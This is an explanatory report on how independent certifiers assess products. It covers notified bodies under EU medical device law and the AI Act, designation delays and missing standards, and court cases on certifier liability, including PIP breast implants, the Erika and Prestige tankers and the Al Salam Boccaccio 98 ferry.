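Independent tests of products already on sale would be more informative than a count of papers, and Project AIR, a European initiative, has shown that such tests are feasible. In one comparison, two commercial programs estimated children's bone age with typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, against 0.68 years for human readers, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*. The researchers found no observable difference between software and people. This is reassuring about those two programs, but bone age is an unusually well-defined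 task. A May 2026 review of software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans found that many CE-marked products could support lung cancer screening but had little high-level clinical evidence, and that hospitals should monitor them after installation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*

Notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates for medical devices of all kinds in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The reasons range from negative assessments and unsatisfactory unannounced audits to bankruptcy and a change of notified body. Team-NB does not give a number for each reason, so the total does not show how many certificates were withdrawn because of a failure.

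### Slow reviews, late files

Manufacturers have complained for years that notified bodies are slow and unpredictable. *New EU rules* (2026), by their association MedTech Europe, sums up the criticism as "unpredictability, inconsistency, and administrative burden". RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the regulations.

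The European Commission largely agrees with the complaint about inconsistency. In the recitals to its 2026 regulation, it found that notified bodies' practices "diverge significantly" and that their timelines often lacked a clear rationale. When a certificate came up for renewal, some bodies reviewed a few documents, while others nearly repeated the first assessment.

The available figures on delay cover all medical devices, from implants to software, so they are only a rough guide to how long the chest software would take. In Team-NB's figures for new certificates, 31 per cent of results were a year or less, 48 per cent were 13 to 18 months and 22 per cent were more than 18 months. The Portuguese institute IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in a survey the Commission released in August 2025, 60 per cent of notified bodies needed 13 to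 18 months to assess both a quality system and a product, and 29 per cent needed 19 to 24 months.

Notified bodies reply that manufacturers account for much of this time. In the survey that IPN summarises, the file was with the manufacturer for 58 per cent of the time on average. The Austrian National Public Health Institute reports that 48 of 52 notified bodies had clients who asked to submit their technical documentation late. At 44 of those 48, such requests affected at least a quarter of the files. These figures come from the notified bodies, which are describing their own customers, but the pattern is plausible because 90 per cent of those customers are small or medium-sized companies.

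The two sides' arguments are compatible. If a certificate takes 13 to 18 months and the notified body accounts for 42 per cent of that, the body itself takes roughly five and a half to seven and a half months. The Commission's new limits will give a body 120 days for the audit, with the product review running alongside it, and another 20 days to issue the certificate, for a total of 140 days after the contract, or just over four and a half months. Many bodies would have to speed up even if every manufacturer answered promptly.

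Notified bodies must also publish yearly reports from 2028. NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* explains that these must give the share of work completed within the time limits and the median duration. They must also give the median cost. At the end of 2025, only 17 of 53 bodies had a system that could supply data on timelines. The reports should settle some of the dispute, but there is a risk in letting manufacturers compare notified bodies by speed and price without a comparable figure for thoroughness.

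By the end of 2025, notified bodies had refused 944 of about 31,100 applications under the MDR, or 3 per cent. In the survey released that August, the most common reasons for refusal were an incomplete application (39 per cent) and a product outside the body's designation (26 per cent), neither of which shows that a reviewer found a dangerous device.

### Who has the expertise

Team-NB argues that its members have assessed AI in medical devices for years and have considerable expertise. It expects the difficulties of the AI Act to be mainly administrative and legal. Its members do have this experience, and the questionnaire was written by people who understand how machine learning systems fail. It is harder to establish whether every notified body has enough such people. The 53 notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff in conformity assessment at the end of 2025, including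 854 with clinical expertise, but the survey gives no number for specialists in machine learning.

The overall number of assessors may no longer be growing. Team-NB reports that its members had 8 per cent fewer assessment staff of their own and 21 per cent fewer subcontractors, the first fall in more than ten years. The Austrian institute, which surveyed all notified bodies, found that total assessment staff was almost unchanged in the second half of 2025, with more employees and fewer contractors. The surveys cover different groups and periods, so both could be right.

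Scarlet NB, a Dutch notified body, certifies only medical software, according to Medtech Insight's *Latest Notified Body Designated Under the EU's MDR Is A Software Specialist*. A specialist can hire the right reviewers more easily than a firm that also inspects implants and syringes, though its income depends on a narrower group of customers.

### A certificate for a language model

In April 2025 the German technology association VDE (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, a tool based on a large language model, in class IIb. VDE's health experts had worked with the company on the project. Heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* reports that the tool answers doctors' questions by searching a database of validated medical sources, and that it gives references with its answers. The article describes Prof. Valmed as the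 first medical language AI approved in that class.

Such a product is harder to assess than the chest software, where a tester can count correct and incorrect results. An answer about treatment can be correct but leave out a warning, or cite a real guideline that does not support it. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge each answer, and doctors can phrase their questions in countless ways. Restricting the model to approved sources makes errors easier to trace, but the model can still misrepresent a source or use the wrong one.

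The notified bodies' questionnaire partly covers devices built on pretrained models. The maker should explain why the model suits the task and show that no test data was used to train it. Showing this may be impossible if another company trained the model on data it does not disclose. If that company replaces the model with a newer one, the maker has to decide whether the replacement is a significant change.

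The notified body certified Prof. Valmed for a stated medical purpose and a defined group of users. Another company that put the same language model into a tool for patients would need a separate assessment.

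## The designation of notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The notified bodies that certify medical software such as Prof. Valmed will soon have to apply a second law, the EU's AI Act. Adopted in 2024, the Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on subjects such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. In the long run, a body will need a designation under the Act to assess systems against these requirements, even if it already has one for medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because member states had been slow to set up the system for assessing conformity.

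### Which systems need a notified body

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people by their faces. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU law regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or is the product itself, if that law requires a third-party assessment.

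For most Annex III purposes, nobody outside the company assesses the AI system before it goes on sale. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, follows the *internal control* procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the AI system does too, and that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then declares conformity itself, as makers of class I medical software do.

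The alternative to internal control is Annex VII, under which a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Among the Annex III purposes, only the biometric ones can require this: recognising people at a distance, sorting them into sensitive categories by their bodily features, and inferring their emotions. A provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) or the Commission's own substitute specifications.

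| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, other than biometrics | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
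| Products under laws in Section B, such as cars, aircraft, marine equipment and now machinery | Whoever the product law requires; most of the AI Act does not apply directly | 2 August 2028 for machinery; otherwise it depends on the product law |

If EU marine equipment law covered the ship-detection cameras in the VerifAI study, they would fall under Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, and the Act would not require a notified body to assess them.

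The 2026 regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only improves convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, for example, a model that predicts busy floors to shorten waiting times would normally be excluded, but one that detects a passenger between closing doors would not.

Adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself make a notified body compulsory. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers keep that option only if they have also applied AI standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

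### The missing standards

Almost none of those AI standards exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards organisations for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

They have since finished one, EN 18286. It covers how providers set up and maintain a quality management system and is part of a larger planned set, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. Providers that follow it can now presume that they meet the corresponding obligations.

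Like a management system certificate, EN 18286 does not cover how well a product performs. A company that sells face-recognition software could comply with it fully and still have no harmonised standard to follow for accuracy or training data, so it would need a notified body. If the other standards are late again, more providers will need notified bodies when few may be available.

Assessors also lack their own standards. In its conformity assessment guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), listed a European framework for assessing AI conformity as still under development.

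### What a notified body may inspect

Suppose a company sells software that recognises banned visitors in a stadium's camera footage. Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation. It can then go further:

1. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary, as far as its task requires.
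2. It can ask the company for more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own.
3. It can have access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets still applies.

If a notified body refuses a certificate because the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years for a biometric system and at most five for an AI system in a regulated product. While a certificate is valid, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the system again.

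These powers exceed anything in Bureau Veritas's guidance for ship systems but fall short of the VerifAI proposal, in which an authority always runs its own test. A notified body has to test only if it is dissatisfied with the company's own results, and a weak assessor may be satisfied too easily.

The restriction on access to the model matters less for a narrow recognition task, where outside testing can reveal a great deal. It becomes a greater obstacle if the notified body suspects that the software relies on a misleading cue, such as a team scarf, because the body would have to show that further tests could not settle the question before it could examine the model.

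For products in Section A, the notified body uses the same powers within the procedure that the product law prescribes. The 2026 regulation extended the Annex VII rules on assessing and auditing the quality management system to these products.

### Independence and competence

Article 31 sets the conditions for designation. It includes the usual limits on ties to the provider and on consultancy, and also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The body must also carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself.

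A notified body must have permanent access to sufficient technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, data and computing. It may use outside experts, but its own staff must know enough to judge the experts' work. A firm of document reviewers therefore cannot subcontract all the machine learning work. The Act sets no minimum number of specialists and does not require them to pass an examination, so the staffing standard depends largely on how strictly each national authority interprets "sufficient".

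An applicant must state which kinds of AI it wants to assess. The 2026 regulation introduced a list of codes for this purpose. Eleven refer to the product laws in Section A, three to biometric systems and eight to types of technology. A body that wanted to assess the chest X-ray software from the previous section would need the codes for medical devices and for systems that process images and video. To assess Prof. Valmed, it would need the code for generative AI. "Agentic AI" falls under a final code for emerging technologies.

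The codes make it harder for a body with experience of X-ray software to claim competence in language models. But they are broad, and one code covers every kind of generative AI, from a tool that drafts letters to one that advises doctors on treatment.

### From application to the public list

Designation follows the general EU procedure. The body applies to its country's notifying authority, which assesses it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. A member state may leave the assessment to its national accreditation body, according to DATUREX's *Notifying authorities*. If anyone objects within the usual time limits, the Commission consults the country and the applicant and decides whether the authorisation is justified. Once a body is designated, the Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list, according to the European Commission's *Article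 35*. The Commission publishes such lists in NANDO, its database of notified bodies.

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act is probably small, though no confirmed count was available in early December 2026. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices systems already on sale. By 17 June 2026, only 9 of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another 12 had a bill pending, had made an announcement or had named one, and 6 had named neither.

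On those figures, between 9 and 21 countries had a notifying authority at that point. Fewer may have been able to process an application, since a newly appointed authority still needs staff and procedures.

Germany planned for the authorities that already designate notified bodies for medical devices or radio equipment to do the same under the AI Act, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, which is responsible for radio equipment. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German TÜV certifiers, reports in *KI-MIG* that Germany's upper house has cleared the national law implementing the Act.

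### A shortcut for existing bodies

The 2026 regulation is meant to speed up designation in two ways. Where a product law provides for it, a body can submit a single application for both that law and the AI Act. One AI Act designation then covers every Section A law under which the body holds a designation. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Council supported this provision during the negotiations, but Parliament had deleted it from its own version.

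The regulation also lets bodies already designated under a Section A law assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

A body may use this shortcut only if its existing designation included an assessment of its independence and competence as Article 31 defines them. It is unclear how many bodies qualify, because an authority that designated a medical device body in 2020 could hardly have checked its expertise against an AI law that did not yet exist.

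According to the regulation's recitals, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for these products take effect. Article 43 itself sets a deadline only for the application and does not state what happens while it is pending. If an authority followed the recitals strictly, a body that applied in January 2028 might have to stop assessing AI systems just as its customers needed certificates.

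### Machinery leaves, medical devices stay

The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A body that assesses an industrial robot will therefore do so under machinery law, without needing an AI Act designation. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

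Medical devices stayed in Section A. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, argues that manufacturers' obligations are the same either way, because a move would have transferred the same requirements into medical device law. However, staying in Section A may mean that Team-NB's members now need an entirely new designation.

By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that overlapping requirements can be dropped. If it takes until then, makers of medical software will have at most a year between learning exactly which requirements apply and having to meet them.

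### Whether the extra time is enough

In support of deferral, the European Commission reported that companies and other interested parties had pointed to delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and to the lack of standards. The legislators concluded that keeping the original dates would raise costs unjustifiably. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, and some would have needed a certificate that nobody was authorised to issue.

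In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB considers one more year too short for medical devices because lawmakers let almost two years pass without enabling countries to designate any notified bodies.

Its own figures on medical certificates support the complaint. Nearly half of new certificates take 13 to 18 months, so a company that needed one by 2 August 2028 would have to apply between February and July 2027. Few bodies are likely to have their AI Act designation by then, so many companies would depend on the shortcut.

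A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the requirements take effect can keep selling the same model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design, which relieves some of the pressure. This helps the maker of a stable product more than a developer that often retrains its model, and it gives companies a reason to release systems shortly before the deadline. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

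Biometric systems may face the worst shortage of notified bodies. Their requirements apply eight months earlier than those for medical devices, and the shortcut does not cover them because it is only for bodies designated under product laws. A company with a new face-recognition system has less than a year, until December 2027, for either the missing standards to be published or a body to be designated and complete the assessment. The new dates will not move again automatically if the standards are late.

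### The Cyber Resilience Act

The same problem has arisen under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has little to do with AI. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and requires a notified body to assess some of the more sensitive ones. Its rules on designation have applied since 11 June 2026. The NANDO database listed no bodies for the Act on 26 June or on 8 September, the date of the latest check by cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law.

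Member states are supposed to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, according to Springlex's *Article 35 Notification* (2024). That target was hard to reach because each designation takes months and no bodies were listed in September.

Certifiers have tested the security of digital products for many years, so a lack of technical expertise probably does not explain the delay. The comparison suggests that national procedures alone can delay designation. It is imperfect, because the list had been open for only three months in September, while countries have been able to designate bodies under the AI Act since August 2025.

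### Private firms applying public law

Some legal scholars object to the certification model itself. The AI Act sets requirements in open terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" training data. For the stadium software, someone has to decide how much more often it may misidentify women than men, or people with dark skin than people with light skin, which is partly a judgement about fundamental rights. Under Annex VII, a private firm makes that judgement while under contract to the company that chose and pays it, and the fans whose faces the software scans have no part in the procedure.

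The usual defence of relying on notified bodies is that governments do not have enough experts to examine every product, while certifiers can spread their experts across many customers and countries. Public authorities also keep control by designating and supervising the notified bodies, and they can order an unsafe system off the market even if it has a certificate. The provider remains responsible for compliance, and the Act requires a procedure for appealing against a notified body's decisions.

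The Act itself reflects part of the objection. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it in place of a notified body. The 2026 regulation adds another exception for certain systems, such as a biometric tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission is responsible for assessing these systems and entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work if the body performs badly.

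This arrangement addresses the objection better than general assurances of independence do, because it stops the provider from choosing a lenient assessor. The EU could extend it to all biometric systems at little cost, since there are probably few of them. Extending it would not help people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan, because the providers of those systems normally assess themselves. Even a private assessor with a conflict of interest might notice faults that such a provider had missed or chosen to ignore.

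### General-purpose models

The notified-body system does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so no notified body certifies a model before release. Developers of these models have separate obligations, which the Commission's AI Office enforces directly. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

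A notified body may still encounter such a model inside a high-risk product. If a company builds a medical assistant on another firm's language model, the two must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This could help the medical company show that its test questions were not in the model's training data. The certificate would cover the assistant for its stated medical purpose, but the same model could be used in thousands of other products without any notified body examining it.

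## Breast implants, oil spills and the liability of certifiers

Certifiers made serious mistakes long before any product contained machine learning, and victims' lawsuits have forced the release of some of the certifiers' confidential files. The best-documented cases concern a breast implant maker, two oil tankers and a passenger ferry.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body based in Cologne, had certified PIP's quality system. The implants had been rupturing unusually often. The French regulator exposed the fraud through an inspection in March 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

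The Court of Justice of the European Union described TÜV's work in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). Under the law at the time, a notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system, examined a dossier on the product's design and made periodic inspections. It could also arrive unannounced, order tests and demand any information it needed, but TÜV announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

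These checks left a gap that PIP could exploit, because a dossier can describe a safe implant and a manual can describe a sound production process while the factory makes something else. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that checking the implants was never its job.

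Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second considered regular, announced visits sufficient as long as nothing had aroused suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required, and the EU judges reached three conclusions:

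- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.
- It did have to be alert. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- Its involvement was meant to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim compensation from it.

An auditor who reads few records will rarely find evidence of a problem, which weakens the duty to act on such evidence. The EU judges partly addressed this by requiring "all due diligence", but left national courts to decide how much checking that meant.

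### How the French cases ended

A lower French court held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, which meant some 1,700 women would have to repay their compensation, but France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018.

The German courts had proceeded on the basis that TÜV never inspected business records, but in the French case TÜV had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). The French judges concluded that TÜV should therefore have investigated further. It might then have noticed that PIP's purchases of approved gel bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

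In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence agreed that TÜV should have noticed this discrepancy. It ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). With more than 13,000 women in the case, the total came to at least €39 million. The Paris appeals court also found TÜV partly liable, but not to women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland. TÜV objected that the appeals court in Versailles had decided differently.

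The Cour de cassation made the finding against TÜV final. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the court held that the company had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance" and set aside the Paris court's limit on liability. In the separate criminal case against PIP's executives, the same court had recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The two findings are compatible because PIP deceived TÜV, but TÜV could have discovered the deception with more care.

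The Medical Device Regulation has since closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now test a sample of devices or of production during their unannounced audits. For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. This is essentially the check that Schmitt said TÜV should have made. But unannounced audits are required only once every five years, so a dishonest manufacturer might face just two in a decade.

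A manufacturer of machine-learning software could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. A notified body could detect this with little effort by comparing a digital fingerprint of the assessed model with one taken from the product in a hospital.

### Two tankers and two legal standards

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker flying the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had taken over classing the ship from Bureau Veritas the year before. Weeks before the ship sank, a RINA surveyor saw corrosion but postponed a closer examination.

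A Paris criminal court convicted RINA in 2008 of causing pollution through negligence. It found that RINA had hastily renewed the ship's certificate under commercial pressure after an inadequate inspection. The Paris appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010. In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld both the conviction and RINA's liability for damages. An international convention on oil pollution directs most claims to the shipowner, but the judges considered RINA's conduct reckless, which removed any protection the convention might have given it.

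RINA had also claimed the immunity of Malta, on whose behalf it had issued certificates. The Paris appeals court held that RINA had waived any immunity, according to the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment (No 28180-20)* (2020), which misidentifies RINA as Bureau Veritas. The French case therefore did not settle whether a classification society that had not waived its immunity could use it against victims.

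The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker classed by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), broke up off Spain in November 2002. Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion, arguing that ABS had surveyed the ship poorly and ignored signs of structural weakness. It cited a fax in which a former captain had complained about the ship's condition. In 2012 a US appeals court ruled for ABS. The judges assumed that a classification society owes a coastal state a duty not to act recklessly, but found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

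Spain would have lost in the American courts even if it had proved ordinary carelessness, and the judges did not find that the surveys had been good. The two tanker cases therefore do not show that ABS was more competent than RINA.

### The *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*

RINA was also the certifier in a much deadlier case, the sinking of the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* in the Red Sea on the night of 2 February 2006, which killed more than 1,000 people. The ship was an Italian ferry from 1968. Its first owner added four decks in the early 1990s and sold it in 1999 to a Panamanian company with Egyptian capital. RINA classed the ship and issued its safety certificates on behalf of Panama.

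inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026) summarises how the court in Genoa reconstructed the accident:

1. A fire broke out in a trailer full of luggage in the ferry's garage.
2. The crew fought it with water, which drained away poorly and made the ship lean to starboard.
3. The captain had the ballast tanks on the port side filled to bring the ship upright.
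4. The full tanks overflowed through air vents. On most ships these discharge over the side, but here they opened into the garage. The extra water made the ship lean further until it capsized.

In a judgment filed on 17 September 2026, the court ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives of the victims. It found that RINA had never adequately pointed out the dangerous vents in the ship's technical documents or imposed an operating restriction because of them. The emergency manual lacked basic instructions for what to do if the ship leaned. All the documents on board were in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read, although a ship's safety management certificate requires information in a language the crew understands. The judge concluded that these omissions had led to the captain's fatal mistake and were the main cause of the sinking. He also listed 22 further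 failings, including RINA's approval of structural changes without enough information.

An earlier accident had also given RINA a reason to re-examine the design. RINA had classed and certified a sister ship, the *Al Salam Petrarca 90*, which caught fire in 2002 (inforMARE, *With regard to the sinking of the Boccaccio, RINA reiterates and confirms*, 2020). That ship also had extra decks, and it capsized after the fire, according to Preve's *Negligence by Rina* (2026). The accident does not prove that RINA knew about the vents.

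The court's own technical experts were more cautious than the judge about the cause. According to Preve, they wrote that better work by RINA would probably have led to a better-run ship, but that it was "impossible to prove that the accident would not have occurred". They also said that RINA "did not cause the ship to capsize" and that the accident had many contributing factors. The judge applied the civil law standard, under which a cause need only be more likely than not. That standard explains how he could find RINA liable without certainty, but it does not fully explain why he ranked its negligence above the fire, the owner's conduct and the poor drainage.

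RINA rejects the judgment, saying that two technical inquiries, one by the flag state, and several criminal and administrative proceedings blamed the owner and the captain. It has appealed, according to Shorouk News' *بعد استئناف شركة رينا على حكم التعويض* (2026), so the finding is not final.

### Why RINA could not claim Panama's immunity

The families waited more than 20 years for a decision, partly because RINA argued that Italian courts had no power to hear the case. RINA had certified the ship on Panama's behalf, and under international law one state's courts may not judge another state's sovereign acts.

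The Genoa court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance, which it gave in *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020). The judges distinguished between working for a state and exercising its sovereign power. RINA had worked for a fee under a private contract with the shipowner. It checked whether the ship met set requirements, while Panama kept the authority to choose and interpret them. If RINA withdrew a certificate and the ship could no longer sail, that was because of the law, not any sovereign decision by RINA. Immunity therefore did not prevent an Italian court from hearing the claim, provided it confirmed these facts.

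Later in 2020 the Italian Supreme Court of Cassation applied this reasoning in a parallel case brought by other families. It overturned a ruling that had granted RINA immunity because certification was a state function.

Both courts decided only where the families could sue, not whether RINA was at fault. The decisions still matter for any private certifier that carries out public duties, because the courts did not let RINA claim state immunity for work a client paid it to do under an ordinary commercial contract.

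### What port inspections add

It is hard to tell from lawsuits how often certifiers fail, because each one covers a particular failure. The most regular public evidence on classification societies comes from ports, where government inspectors board foreign ships and detain those with serious faults. The inspectors then judge whether the recognised organisation that certified the ship should have caught the fault.

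The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement between European and Canadian port authorities, ranks recognised organisations by the ship detentions over three years that inspectors blame on them. For the largest societies, these detentions have typically amounted to well under 1 per cent of inspections.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't give an error rate for surveys. A port inspector with limited time may check the lifeboats and fire doors without noticing where the ballast vents discharge. Some faults also develop after the survey, and inspectors can disagree about which ones the surveyor should have seen. But ports deliberately inspect riskier ships more often, which can make a society's record look worse than its average work.

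Disasters are even less useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose three wrongly issued certificates have led to famous accidents. If 1 in 100 bad certificates leads to such an accident, there were about 300 bad certificates, but if 1 in 10,000 does, there were about 30,000. Nobody knows the true proportion, because most bad certificates cause no harm that anyone traces back to them. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of certificates issued.

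A certifier's clean record can be misleading, as the PIP case shows. Before March 2010, anyone counting known failures would have counted TÜV's visits to the company as successes. A better estimate of the failure rate would require an independent team to repeat a random sample of surveys and audits and compare the results with the original certificates.

The European Commission assesses each classification society the EU recognises at least every two years, with inspections by the European Maritime Safety Agency. It can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the relevant work or withdraw its recognition. The EU built much of this system after the *Erika* and *Prestige* oil spills. The system gives societies a reason to correct weak procedures before an accident, though inspectors see only a sample of the societies' work.

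### Changing society to avoid repairs

An owner who faces an expensive repair may look for a more lenient classification society, a practice known as class hopping. Owners also change societies after a sale or to pay lower fees, so a change alone, such as the *Erika*'s 18 months before it sank, does not show that the owner was avoiding repairs. There is no reliable count of class hopping because owners have no reason to disclose it.

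EU law is meant to make class hopping pointless. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, and the new one may issue certificates only once the owner has completed overdue surveys and outstanding repairs. IACS has similar rules for transfers between its members.

These rules work only if the old society has recorded the defect. A surveyor who expects the owner to leave may ask for a smaller repair or allow more time. The ship then stays with the society, and the concession doesn't appear in the transfer records or the port statistics. The Gujarat experiment, which changed how auditors were chosen and paid, gives more direct evidence on this kind of pressure.

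### Who bears the loss

The four cases involved different failures, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have prevented another:

| Case | Main failure | Check that might have helped | Legal result for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Fraud by the client, combined with a narrow audit | Comparing gel purchases with implant sales | Liable in France |
| *Erika* | Weak follow-up of known corrosion, under commercial pressure | Measuring the steel before renewing the certificate | Criminal conviction and damages |
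| *Prestige* | Alleged weak surveys, never proved in court | Closer examination of the ageing hull | No liability, because Spain could not show recklessness |
| *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* | Poor review of the design, manuals and crew's language | Tracing the vents and testing the emergency instructions with the crew | Liable at first instance; appeal pending |

Greater independence alone would not have led PIP's auditors to discover the false gel if they had still ignored the invoices. In the case of the *Erika*, the surveyor had already seen corrosion and the society still let the ship sail, so more thorough audits might not have prevented the oil spill.

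Victims often turn to the certifier because the company mainly responsible cannot pay. PIP went bankrupt, AP reports, and the women then sought compensation from TÜV. In Italy, according to Preve, a party that bears even a small share of the blame may have to pay the victims' full compensation. This protects victims when the other wrongdoers have no money, but a certifier can end up paying for far more than its share of the harm.

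Certifiers' contracts usually cap their liability to the customer. These contracts do not normally bind a drowned passenger's family, but the family still has to prove negligence, or sometimes recklessness, in a court that accepts the case. Relatives of those who died on the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* asked for €300 million and won about a fifth of that, according to Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026). Families who had previously received nothing were awarded €100,000 to €150,000 each.

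After the *Prestige* spill, the shipowner's insurer and an international compensation fund together offered about €172 million. Spanish courts later put the losses at well over €1 billion. Since ABS owed nothing, Spain's taxpayers and coastal businesses bore most of the difference unless they could recover it from the shipowner or its insurer.

States that delegate surveys face a similar gap. If a court orders an EU member state to compensate victims because of a recognised organisation's negligence, the state can recover money from that organisation. But EU law lets the two agree to cap this recovery at as little as €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. At these minimums, a state ordered to pay a sum the size of the Genoa award would recover less than 7 per cent of it.

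Certifiers argue that unlimited liability would be out of proportion to their fees and could drive them out of risky work, where outside checks are most useful. This argument justifies some limit, since no survey fee could cover the cost of a major oil spill, but not a limit so low that careless work costs less than careful work. A higher cap backed by compulsory insurance would leave more money for victims and give insurers a reason to examine how the certifier works before setting its premium.

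## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

A French court blamed commercial pressure for the *Erika*'s hasty certificate, but one case cannot show how often such pressure changes an assessor's findings. Four economists measured this for private environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

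### Audits for less than the cost of the tests

The High Court of Gujarat introduced private audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

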